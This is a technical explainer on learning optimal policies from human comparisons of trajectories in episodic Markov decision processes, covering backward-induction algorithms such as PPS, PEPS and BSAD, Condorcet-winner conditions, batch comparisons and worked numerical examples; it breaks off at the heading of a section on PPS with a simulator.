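# Learning an optimal policy from comparisons of whole trajectories in episodic Markov decision processes

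## States, trajectories, comparisons and the goal of learning

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a person's comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program (the learner, or agent) tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it did. In the preference-based version, instead of receiving a reward, the learner produces two stretches of behaviour and a person picks the better one. The learner must work out the best way of acting from many such answers. Most methods first use the answers to estimate a reward. A more direct approach works backwards through the task, settling the last decision first, then the one before it, and so on. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach with two algorithms,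 Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) and Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) also takes it, with Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD).

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) showed one annotator pairs of simulated flights by a small quadrotor that was learning to fly continuous loops. The annotator looked at 1,064 pairs, skipped those that were impossible to judge and gave 1,000 valid answers. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had earlier written a reward formula for the manoeuvre, with terms for staying in the plane of the circle, moving along it and avoiding jerky commands. Excluding ties, the flight with the higher formula score was the one the annotator chose in only 60.7% of pairs,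 compared with 50% expected by chance. The study used only one annotator, but unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the mismatch.

The same problem arises with chatbots. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) compare whole conversations because a single turn is hard to judge. A chatbot that asks the user for more detail may look less helpful than one that answers at once, but a rater cannot know which was better before seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

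### The environment and the value of an action

The usual model for both cases is the episodic Markov decision process, which has S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Each episode starts in a fixed or random state. At each step h, the learner observes the state sₕ and picks an action aₕ, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability Pₕ(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the step, the current state and the action. In the chatbot case, the state is the dialogue so far, the action is the next reply, and the randomness comes from the user's response.

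A policy π prescribes an action for every state at every step. The states and actions of one episode form a trajectory τ, and a partial trajectory runs from some step to the end. There are A^(SH) deterministic policies, which for 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions already comes to about 10¹⁵, so pitting whole policies against one another is hopeless and the learner has to decide state by state. (The two papers count states differently. In Zhang and colleagues the same S states can occur at every step, which leaves up to S × H decisions. Xu and colleagues give each step its own group of states, and their S is the total.)

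Behind the answers the theory places a hidden reward f(τ), which the learner never sees. The value Vₕ^π(s) is the expected reward from step h to the end for a learner that starts in state s and follows π. The action value Qₕ^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the learner takes action a at step h and follows π only afterwards. An optimal policy π⋆ has the highest expected value at the start of the episode, and V⋆ and Q⋆ are its value and action value. The value gap of an action is what the learner loses by taking it once and acting optimally from then on:

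Δₕ(s, a) = V⋆ₕ(s) − Q⋆ₕ(s, a)

Suppose asking the user for detail leads to an average reward of 0.8 and answering at once leads to 0.5, when the best possible replies follow in both cases. Answering at once then has a value gap of 0.3, and asking has a gap of zero. The learner finds the optimal policy by identifying the action with zero gap in every state and at every step. It does not need the sizes of the other gaps, but it needs more comparisons when they are small.

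### Rewards that add up and rewards that do not

Xu and colleagues use the classical form of reward, a sum over steps: f(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … up to step H. Zhang and colleagues allow any function that assigns a number between 0 and some constant D to a complete or partial trajectory. This wider form covers judgements that do not split into steps, such as how smooth a flight looks, which depends on how each movement follows from the one before.

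When a trajectory's score is a sum of rewards, the rewards already collected stay the same however the learner continues, so the best action in a state does not depend on how the learner got there. With an arbitrary f, it can depend on all the earlier steps. For example, f might work like a combination lock, assigning 1 to one exact sequence of H actions and 0 to all others. Zhang and colleagues note that without some regularity in f, learning the optimal policy can take on the order of A^H samples, which is more than a trillion for four actions and 20 steps.

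BSAD therefore assumes that one deterministic policy π⋆ is optimal from every state at every step, so that Vₕ^π⋆(s) is the maximum of Vₕ^π(s) over all policies π, for every h and s. Summed rewards always satisfy this. The assumption does restrict general rewards, because the best policy for the whole trajectory must also produce the best ending when a person judges the ending by itself. It fails if the landing that looks best by itself is the wrong one for the flight that the best policy produces. For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues also assume that each state has a unique optimal action. Where both conditions hold, the learner can solve even the combination lock, provided a correct ending gets a higher reward than an incorrect one. It can find the last digit, keep it, find the digit before it, and so on, which takes a few dozen trials instead of the trillion that blind search needed. This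 all assumes that people can judge the second half of a trajectory without the first.

### What one answer tells

In a comparison, a person sees two trajectories and answers with one bit. Both papers let the learner ask about partial trajectories. Xu and colleagues compare single trajectories, while Zhang and colleagues compare two batches of M trajectories and ask which batch is better on average, as a person might watch several flights from each of two controllers before choosing one.

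A link function u turns the difference in hidden reward, x = f(τ₁) − f(τ₀), into the probability that the person prefers τ₁. When two batches are compared, x is the difference between their average hidden rewards. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) requires that u never decrease as x grows and that u(x) + u(−x) = 1, so that swapping the two sides swaps the probabilities and equal rewards give one half. The table shows the link functions that matter most here and the probability that the better side wins for four reward differences. The linear link has a slope of 1/4 to match the logistic curve near zero.

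| Link function | u(x) | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 1/(1 + exp(−x)) | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 1/2 + x/4, for x from −2 to 2 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 0–1 | 1 if x > 0, 0 if x < 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues print the logistic formula without its minus sign, which would make the better side lose more often than it wins. The error doesn't affect their analysis, which uses the 0–1 link. That link makes the strong assumption that a person averages M trajectories without error and always picks the side with the higher average, however close the two are. The drone annotator did not meet this assumption, declaring 76 of the 1,000 valid pairs a tie. Zhang and colleagues say that other link functions require only a change to the definition of the preference gap, the margin by which the best action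 wins its comparisons.

Noise in the answers can show how much two rewards differ. Under the logistic link, if a person prefers one trajectory 73% of the time, inverting the formula gives a reward difference of about 1. A person who never errs reveals only which reward is larger. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved this for unlimited data and concluded that error-free comparisons of single trajectories are not enough to find an optimal policy in a random environment. For example, the order of three outcomes does not determine whether getting the middle one for certain is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Comparing batches of trajectories avoids this problem, because the average reward over many trajectories depends on how large the rewards are as well as their order.

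No link function of this kind can reveal the absolute level of reward. Add a constant b to the reward of every trajectory, and the difference becomes

(f(τ₁) + b) − (f(τ₀) + b) = f(τ₁) − f(τ₀)

so every answer keeps its old probability. Rewards of 3 and 5 produce the same answers as rewards of 103 and 105. For a summed reward even the division among steps is partly hidden: pay one point more for entering a state and one point less for leaving it, and the total over the trajectory stays the same. Xu and colleagues draw the consequence that standard methods such as Q-learning, which work by estimating action values, do not carry over directly, since comparisons give no unbiased estimate of those values. The loss is harmless for the goal itself, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out, because a uniform shift raises every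 policy's value by the same amount. The value gap is a difference too, and it survives the shift. An algorithm that only ever compares actions taken in the same state asks for nothing that the answers cannot supply.

### The one-state case

With a single state and a single step, the problem becomes the dueling bandit problem. The learner has K arms and repeatedly picks two of them to compare. Arm i wins against arm j with an unknown probability q(i, j), which stays fixed and doesn't depend on earlier comparisons. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, say that i beats j if q(i, j) exceeds one half, and measure the difficulty of telling them apart by the margin q(i, j) − 1/2. The number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average,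 about 185 comparisons are enough to estimate a winning probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, while estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 18,400.

The best arm is less obvious than with numerical rewards because preferences can be cyclic, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Most work therefore assumes a Condorcet winner, an arm that beats every other arm. In a known guarantee, the number of duels needed to find this winner with error probability at most δ is on the order of log(1/δ) · Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ², where the sum is over the other arms and Δᵢ is the margin by which the winner beats arm i. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) show in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* that far fewer duels can be enough when the winner nearly ties with a rival, because a clear loss to any third arm rules that rival out.

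The backward algorithms set up one dueling bandit in each state at each step. An arm is an action followed by the continuation policy, which is the actions already fixed for all later steps. Unlike in an ordinary bandit, the learner cannot choose which state it is in, and it sees the result of an action only through a random trajectory. Because of this randomness, the action with the higher expected reward can lose most of its comparisons.

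### Success and cost

Zhang and colleagues aim at exact identification: the learner stops at some point and returns a policy that equals π⋆ with probability at least 1 − δ. Xu and colleagues aim at ε-optimal identification, in which the returned policy π̂ need only satisfy

V⋆(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) ≤ ε

with the same probability, where s₀ is the starting state. (They print the difference the other way round, which would let every policy pass.) The two goals can come apart widely. Suppose the returned policy errs in one state only, where the mistake costs 0.2, and an episode that otherwise follows the optimal policy reaches that state one time in a hundred. The loss at the start is 0.002, which is well within a tolerance of ε = 0.01, yet exact identification has failed. Exact identification also breaks down if two actions are equally good, for then no number of comparisons will separate them and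 the learner never stops.

The common name for this family of tasks is best policy identification, as in the title of *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026). A learner for such a task consists of a policy for exploring, a rule for what to recommend and a rule for when to stop (*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

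Much of the literature aims for low regret instead of identifying the optimal policy. Regret is the value lost in each episode relative to the optimal policy, summed over all episodes. It counts every bad action the learner tries, whereas identification doesn't penalize bad actions taken while gathering data. A low-regret learner never has to commit to an answer, and may keep testing a doubtful action forever, provided the tests become rare. An identification algorithm converts easily into a low-regret one: given T episodes, it sets δ to 1/T, identifies the best policy and follows it for the remaining episodes. Used this way, BSAD has regret that grows only logarithmically with T. Conversely, picking at random among the policies a low-regret learner has used gives a nearly optimal policy, but isn't guaranteed to give the optimal one.

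Sample complexity is the number of episodes run in the environment (Xu and colleagues count single steps, with H steps per episode), and query complexity is the number of comparisons people make. Xu and colleagues separate the two because human answers often take more resources to collect than exploration does. The drone study supports this, with a training budget of 30 million simulated steps for its 1,000 answers. The difference can disappear without a simulator. Novoseller and colleagues consider robots that work with people, where running a trial takes as many resources as asking about it. When a question compares batches, with M trajectories on each side, it counts as one comparison but gives a person 2M trajectories to watch. Zhang and colleagues argue that this should not be essentially harder than judging a single pair as long as M stays moderate, but they did not test it on people.

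### Origins

Yue and Joachims studied dueling bandits in 2009. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, at first for the same idea, and now usually covers more kinds of feedback. Theory lagged behind practice, and *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) credits the first regret guarantee to Dueling Posterior Sampling, a 2019 method by Novoseller and colleagues that estimates the hidden reward. That guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't bound the regret after any particular number of episodes. Xu and colleagues gave the first finite-time guarantees in 2020, with explicit bounds on both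 steps and comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues added bounds that adapt to the difficulty of the particular problem in 2024. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) still finds only a few works that bring preferences into reinforcement learning theory. Some of the newest, such as *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026), bound regret but don't address exact identification.

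## When the better action wins the comparison

A learner can find the best action in a state from comparisons only if that action is the Condorcet winner there, meaning it beats every other action more than half the time. Zhang and colleagues state this as a requirement for any comparison-based algorithm. The action with the highest expected reward doesn't always meet it.

### Luck in a single trajectory

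Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment of two steps. In the starting state, action 1 leads with probability 1/D to a state that pays D, and otherwise to a state that pays 1 − ε. Action 2 always leads to a state that pays 1. The expected reward of action 1 is

D · (1/D) + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε) = 1 + (1 − 1/D)(1 − ε)

With D = 10 and ε = 0.1, action 1 has an expected reward of 1.81 and action 2 has an expected reward of 1. But a person who sees one trajectory of each and always picks the higher reward prefers action 1 only when the jackpot comes up, which happens one time in ten.

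More comparisons make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. After a thousand such comparisons, action 2 has won about 900, and the learner is almost certain that action 2 is better. A large value gap does not prevent this either. With D = 100, the gap rises from 0.81 to 0.89, but action 1 wins only one comparison in a hundred.

Action 1 is more likely to win when batches are compared instead of single trajectories. Zhang and colleagues give no win probabilities for their example, but they can be calculated from the payoffs. If k of the M trajectories in action 1's batch hit the jackpot, their total is 10k + 0.9(M − k), against a total of M for action 2. Action 1 wins if 9.1k > 0.1M, so for any batch size up to 90 a single jackpot is enough. The chance of at least one jackpot is 1 − 0.9^M, which first exceeds one half at M = 7. The table shows this probability next to the one for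 a person whose answers follow the logistic link, also calculated from the payoffs.

| Batch size M | Action 1 wins, error-free answers | Action 1 wins, logistic answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

At M = 1, action 1 wins more often when the person makes mistakes according to the logistic link than when the answers are error-free. Without a jackpot, action 1 trails by only 0.1, so it still wins nearly half the time under the logistic link. With a jackpot, it leads by 9 and wins almost always. Error-free answers ignore the size of the difference, so action 1 loses every comparison without a jackpot. The logistic link's advantage depends on the scale of the rewards, though. If every reward is ten times as large, which is equivalent to the person being ten times as sensitive to differences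 in reward, action 1 wins only 34% of single comparisons under the logistic link. As batches grow, error-free answers become the better option. The error-free column approaches 1, while the logistic column levels off at 0.69, the logistic probability for a difference of 0.81.

### A cycle of three policies

With two actions there is at least a winner, even if it is the wrong one. With three there may be none. Xu and colleagues prove this with an environment in which only the first action matters:

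| First action | Possible rewards | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 |
| a₁ | always 0.02 | 0.020 |
| a₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.300 |

Suppose the answers are error-free and each comparison shows one trajectory per side. Action a₁ beats a₀ whenever a₀ gives a reward of 0.01, which happens 80% of the time. Action a₂ beats a₁ whenever a₂ gives any reward, which happens 60% of the time. But a₂ beats a₀ only when a₂ gives 0.5 and a₀ gives 0.01, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. So, more often than not, a₀ beats a₂, a₂ beats a₁, and a₁ beats a₀. Action a₁ wins by the widest margin, against a₀, even though it is the worst of the three actions and has a tenth of a₀'s value.

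When comparisons are noiseless, the win rates don't single out any action, and Xu and colleagues conclude that there is no unique optimal policy. In terms of the hidden reward, however, a₂ is clearly the unique optimal action.

They do not consider batches here, but batches of two are enough to remove the cycle. The total reward for a₂ is at least 0.5 unless both trajectories give zero reward, which leaves a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The total for a₀ is 0.02 with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and otherwise at least 1.01, which a₂ cannot match. Action a₂ therefore beats a₀ with probability 0.84 × 0.64 ≈ 0.54 and a₁ with probability 0.84, so it is the Condorcet winner. The other two actions are still in the wrong order, since a₁ beats a₀ 64% of the time, and correcting this takes batches of four. That does not matter here because learning an optimal policy requires only the best action.

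### What single comparisons cannot settle

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that it can be impossible for any method, not just counting wins, to work out the optimal policy from the win rates between individual outcomes, even if the learner knows every transition probability and every win rate exactly. Both proofs use a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. Action a leads to outcome s₁ or s₃, and action b always leads to s₂.

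One proof gives a numerical example of the limit that Skalse and colleagues found for error-free answers. The choice is between s₂ for certain and a gamble with an even chance of s₁ or s₃. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 for s₁, s₂ and s₃ produce the same answers as rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. The certain option is worth 0 under both sets, but the gamble is worth −0.25 under the first and 0.25 under the second.

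The other proof allows noisy answers but leaves the link function unknown. Say s₁ beats s₂ with probability 0.7, s₂ beats s₃ with probability 0.8, and s₁ beats s₃ with probability 0.903. The logistic link produces these numbers from rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A second link, which climbs with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and about half as steeply beyond it, produces them from rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The gamble beats the sure thing in expected reward if s₁ has a probability above 0.621 in the first case and above 0.6 in the second. At 0.61 the two explanations recommend different actions, and no further comparisons of single outcomes can decide between them. (Wang and colleagues print the probabilities the other way round, 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃, which makes the sure thing better under both links. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

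The gamble wins 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5% of its comparisons with the sure thing, so a learner that counts wins would choose it in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

Methods that estimate a reward usually avoid this problem by assuming a known link, and Wang and colleagues also require its slope to stay above some positive constant. The backward algorithms never turn win rates into rewards, so they don't need the link's exact shape, but they still need some connection between winning and value. Xu and colleagues assume this connection, while Zhang and colleagues get it by changing the question.

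### Assuming that higher value wins

The assumption in Xu and colleagues concerns policies, with the luck of their trajectories already averaged in. There must be a constant C₀ > 0 such that, for any state s and any two policies where π₁ has the higher value from s,

Pr(a trajectory of π₁ beats a trajectory of π₂) − 1/2 ≥ C₀ · (V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s))

The margin of victory must grow at least in proportion to the difference in value. The policy with the highest value is then the Condorcet winner. If the best action beats the chosen one by a margin of at most m, the chosen action's value is at most m/C₀ lower. This bound matters for the guarantees of PPS and PEPS.

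This assumption excludes the troublesome cases by definition. The jackpot example and the cycle both violate it for error-free single comparisons. In the example with the unknown link, it excludes the logistic explanation, under which the gamble wins slightly more than half its comparisons despite being worth less. Xu and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in two cases.

The first is a linear link, where a trajectory's winning margin is a constant C′ times the difference in reward. The expected value of a difference is the difference of the expected values, so averaging over the randomness of both policies gives a margin of exactly C′ · (V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s)). Rare jackpots are weighted correctly because a jackpot 90 times as large as the usual shortfall also shifts the probability 90 times as much. But a probability can't exceed 1, so C′ must be small when rewards vary widely. In the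 jackpot example, the largest difference is 9, which limits C′ to 1/18, so action 1 can win at most 0.5 + 0.81/18 ≈ 54.5% of single comparisons. The better action wins more often than not, but the learner needs many comparisons to detect such a small margin.

In the second case, the environment has no randomness, and the answers favour the higher reward by a fixed margin c, whatever the size of the difference. A deterministic policy then produces one trajectory from each state, so the worse action can't get a higher reward by luck. Xu and colleagues scale values to lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of c is always at least c times the value difference, and C₀ = c works. A puzzle or a simulated robot without disturbances can satisfy these conditions, but a chatbot can't because the user's next message is random.

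Xu and colleagues add that the assumption holds under the Bradley–Terry model. This is true if the logistic curve is applied to the values of the two policies. Most of the literature applies it to the rewards of two trajectories, and the assumption can then fail, as the 34% in the rescaled jackpot example shows. Both of the proven cases also satisfy two regularity properties that some dueling bandit algorithms need. For three policies ranked by value, the margin by which the best beats the worst must be at least as large as the margin between either neighbouring pair, and no larger than the sum of those two margins.

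### Comparing averages

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption about policies and ask about batches. Their first lemma states that the optimal action is the Condorcet winner in every state once M is of the order D²/Δ², where D is the upper limit on the reward of a trajectory and Δ is the smallest value gap. The proof takes a few lines. Pair the trajectories of the best action with those of a rival, and let X₁, …, X_M be the differences in reward. Each lies between −D and D, and each has mean Δ, the rival's value gap. The best action can lose only if the average of these differences falls short of its mean by at least Δ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a shortfall:

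Pr(best action loses) ≤ exp(−2MΔ²/(2D)²) = exp(−MΔ²/(2D²))

For M ≥ 8D²/Δ², the right-hand side is at most e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, well below one half. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the reward function, so it also covers trajectory scores that can't be split into per-step rewards.

In the jackpot example, where Δ = 0.81 and D = 10, the formula gives a batch size of about 1,220, but the true requirement is 7. Part of the excess comes from the constant 8, which guarantees a 98% win rate when anything above 50% would be enough. Requiring only a majority lowers the bound to 212. Another part comes from the range. The formula allows for differences from −10 to 10, but in this example they run from −0.1 to 9, and using that range as well lowers the bound to 44. The rest arises because the inequality behind the formula must hold for every distribution with the same range and mean. The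 gap widens as the jackpot grows, because the formula grows with D² while the true requirement grows roughly as 0.69D. At D = 100 the two are about 100,000 and 69.

The lemma proves that a large enough batch size M exists, but it is a poor guide to how large M must be. Its formula also contains the smallest value gap, which a learner with no access to rewards doesn't know in advance. The main theorem for BSAD assumes that M is large enough. Choosing a very large M would be safer, but each answer would then require more episodes.

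Comparing batches of trajectories also overcomes both impossibility results. In the error-free example, one action leads to s₁ or s₃ with equal probability, and the other always leads to s₂. In single comparisons, the first action wins half the time under either set of rewards. With batches of two, it wins under the first set only if both trajectories reach s₁, which has a probability of 25%. Under the second set, it wins if at least one trajectory reaches s₁, which has a probability of 75%. The comparisons therefore favour the right action under each set of rewards.

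The reasoning is similar for an unknown link, although Zhang and colleagues do not spell it out. As M grows, the difference between the two averages settles near the value gap Δ. The best action then wins with probability near u(Δ), which exceeds one half for every continuous, strictly increasing link. The learner does not need to know the link's shape, provided that people respond to the average.

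### Can people judge an average?

Zhang and colleagues defend that proviso with examples from practice. Someone evaluating a language model can read several responses from each candidate before deciding which gives better ones on the whole, and someone training a drone can look at success rate and stability. They add that the trajectories in a comparison start from the same state and so resemble one another, which should make the better side easier to spot. This is plausible for 7 trajectories on each side, but with 1,220 on each side, an annotator would have to watch 2,440 flights to give a single answer, more than the drone annotator saw in the whole study.

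Psychologists have tested a simpler version of the task, with numbers in place of flights. In *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015) showed people 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers at two per second and asked for the average. Estimates correlated with the true averages at 0.66, and at 0.64 when there were 16 numbers. The typical error was about 7 to 8 points regardless of how many numbers people saw. People gave more weight to the latest numbers and slightly underestimated the average.

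When this experiment used skewed distributions, all 18 participants gave estimates closer to the mean than to the median. This matters for the jackpot example because a person who compared the typical trajectory of each side would almost always favour action 2, whose 1 beats the usual 0.9, and larger batches would strengthen the mistake. However, *Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences* reports that people became slower and less confident as the numbers varied more, which is when batches are needed.

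Research on choice gives more reason for doubt. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, review experiments in which people learn about gambles by sampling outcomes. People in these experiments choose as if they gave rare events less weight than their probability warrants. For events with a probability of 5% or less, choices after sampling differed from choices after reading a description by 13.3 percentage points on average. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives an example close to the case of D = 10. When offered either a 10% chance of £10 or a certain £1, most people take the gamble if they read the odds, but take the certain £1 if they have to discover the odds themselves.

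These results don't show that batch comparisons would fail. The two options in the £10 example have the same expected value, whereas action 1 is worth 81% more than action 2. Small samples also often miss the rare event, which can produce the same pattern without any error of judgement. A moderate discount on jackpots would do little harm here. In a batch of seven with one jackpot, a person who treated the 10 as a 2 would still get 7.4 for action 1 against 7 for action 2, and choose action 1. They would choose wrongly only if they dismissed the jackpot as a fluke.

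A more basic difficulty is that a group can have qualities that none of its members has. For this reason, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, train generative models on comparisons between groups of outputs. A picture of a male software engineer is no better or worse than one of a female engineer, but a set of pictures showing only men is worse than a mixed set. Their method therefore assigns the reward to the group. If people judge batches of flights in this way, they may prefer a consistent controller to a better but erratic one, and the lemma no longer applies because the answer doesn't depend on the average alone. The experiment gives no direct evidence of how people judge averages. For the task of generating random integers, a rule favouring uniform numbers, not human judgement, produced the roughly 3,000 pairs of groups in the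 training data.

### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Everything so far supposes that people respond to the reward a trajectory collected. They might instead respond to how well the learner decided. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret in this sense. They illustrate it with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape and another that is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet. The second car has collected more reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the first. (This regret belongs to one trajectory and is different from the regret that a learner accumulates over many episodes.) The regret of a trajectory is the sum of the value gaps of its actions:

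regret(τ) = Δ₁(s₁, a₁) + Δ₂(s₂, a₂) + …

A trajectory made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret, however badly it turned out.

Knox and colleagues do not discuss backward algorithms, but their model can be applied to them. Suppose the learner compares the best action in state s with a rival a, and the continuation policy is already optimal. Every value gap after the first action is then zero in both trajectories, whichever states they pass through, so the first trajectory always has regret 0 and the second always has regret Δₕ(s, a). Because the randomness of the environment does not affect these regrets, an error-free person would always choose the best action, and a person with logistic answers would choose it with probability u(Δₕ(s, a)). In the jackpot example this probability is 69% at M = 1, whereas judgements of reward approach that level only with very large batches. Cycles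 cannot occur either, because each action's regret is a fixed number.

This also removes the obstacle of error-free answers. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. Someone who judges reward ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Someone who judges regret prefers both risky outcomes to the safe one if the win is 11, but prefers the safe outcome to both risky ones if the win is 9.

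The inference depends on the backward order. If the continuation policy makes a mistake in some later state, each trajectory that passes through that state has extra regret, and luck affects the comparison again to that extent. The inference also depends on people being able to tell a good decision from a bad one, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely when people lack expertise. Anyone who can do this could probably compare the two actions directly, without seeing how they turned out. Xu and colleagues list such comparisons as a separate kind of feedback.

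The evidence that people judge by regret comes from 1,812 preferences given by 50 online workers, who learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid and then compared short stretches of driving. The regret model predicted their choices better than the sum of rewards did, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where uninformed guessing scores 0.69. But moves in this game had no random effects. Knox and colleagues note that in a deterministic environment the two models make identical predictions for segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, which are the comparisons that backward algorithms use. The data show that people consider where the vehicle started and ended up as well as the reward collected within a short clip, but not whether they make allowances for bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that training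 or the interface influences which they do.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge regret but the algorithm's designer assumes they judge reward, a method for estimating rewards learns the negative of the value gap instead. If it learns this without error, the set of optimal policies is unchanged, and choosing the highest-scoring action in each state is already optimal. For BSAD, the same mistake would waste trajectories, since batches add nothing when single comparisons are already free of luck. The opposite mistake is more serious. A learner that assumes regret and compares single trajectories, when people actually favor lucky outcomes, would face the 10% win rate of the jackpot example and settle on the wrong action with growing confidence.

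## Choosing actions backwards from the last step

A learner that sees rewards can solve an episodic decision process backwards, with numbers. It writes down the best reward available in each state at the last step, then uses those numbers to value the states one step earlier, and so on to the start:

V⋆ₕ(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ Pₕ(s′ | s, a) · V⋆ₕ₊₁(s′) }, with the sum over next states s′

This rule is the Bellman update, and most standard algorithms rely on some form of it. It needs the reward for the current action and the values of the states that may follow. A learner that receives only comparisons has neither, but it can still work backwards by storing the actions it has chosen for later steps instead of values.

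### A two-step example

Suppose that going left from the start leads to state L, where one action gives a reward of 5 and the other gives 0. Going right leads to state R, where the actions give rewards of 3 and 2. The first step gives no reward, nothing is random, and the person always prefers the higher reward.

If the learner can see rewards, it assigns a value of 5 to L and 3 to R, so it goes left. With comparisons, it learns the better action in each state, but not which state is better. Noisy answers would not tell it this either, because they reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 8 and 7 in R would produce the same answers as 3 and 2, but going right would then be best.

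The learner therefore also needs to compare two trajectories from the start. One goes left to L, the other goes right to R, and each takes the winning action there. The person sees 5 against 3 and correctly prefers left. With the later actions fixed, the choice at the start is a dueling bandit with two arms.

The order in which the learner chooses actions matters. If it compares left with right while still acting at random in the second step, left yields 5 or 0 and right yields 3 or 2, so left wins half the time. Larger batches don't help, because both actions average 2.5.

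A wrong choice at the second step is worse than an unsettled one. If the learner has fixed the action that pays 0 in L, the comparison at the start is 0 against 3, and right wins however often it is repeated. The learner's policy then earns 3 instead of 5, and the learner is unlikely to notice the mistake later because this policy never visits L. An error in R alone does not have this effect, since left still wins by 5 to 2.

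People could also compare the two first actions without seeing what follows, but in this example that would be useless because neither action gives an immediate reward. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, study a setting where such comparisons make sense. A recommendation page shows a user two items, the user clicks on one, and the pair shown affects what the user wants next. They define an item's loss as the probability that it loses to a randomly chosen rival. The learner can estimate this probability without bias from the clicks, so it can use value-based methods again. However, the total is then a sum of win rates rather than hidden rewards, and they note that neither kind of feedback reduces directly to the other.

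### Policy search by dynamic programming

The idea of working backwards with decisions is older than its use with preferences. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003), in *Policy Search by Dynamic Programming*, introduced it for learners that do see rewards. Their algorithm, PSDP, starts with a guess μₜ of how often a good policy visits each state at each step t. It then goes from the last step to the first and chooses, from some restricted class of policies,

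πₜ = the policy π′ that maximizes the average of V(s; π′, πₜ₊₁, …) over states s drawn from μₜ

where V(s; π′, πₜ₊₁, …) is the expected reward for following π′ for one step and the already chosen policies after that. *Structure Matters* (2024) describes each of these stages as a contextual bandit problem, meaning a one-step choice in which the best action depends on the state.

Bagnell and colleagues argue that PSDP is safer than backing up values. Value iteration can amplify a small error in its estimates by steering the learner towards the states where the error lies. PSDP avoids this because it evaluates each action by running the policies that will actually follow it. In a simulation of a two-legged walking robot, PSDP took its guess of the state distribution from a simpler policy search. Its policy then incurred a 31% lower penalty per step than the one that search had found.

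One version of PSDP, for problems with two actions, comes close to learning from comparisons. It samples some states and estimates the value of both actions in each by simulation. From each pair of estimates it computes a label, which is the better action, and a weight, which is the size of the difference. It then looks for a linear rule that reproduces the labels, counting each error by its weight. A comparison supplies the label but not the weight. The weight matters when one rule has to cover many states and can't get all of them right, because the errors should then fall in states where the two actions differ little in value. If a table stores a separate action for each state, the labels are enough, because the learner can choose the better action in each state independently.

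### PPS with a simulator

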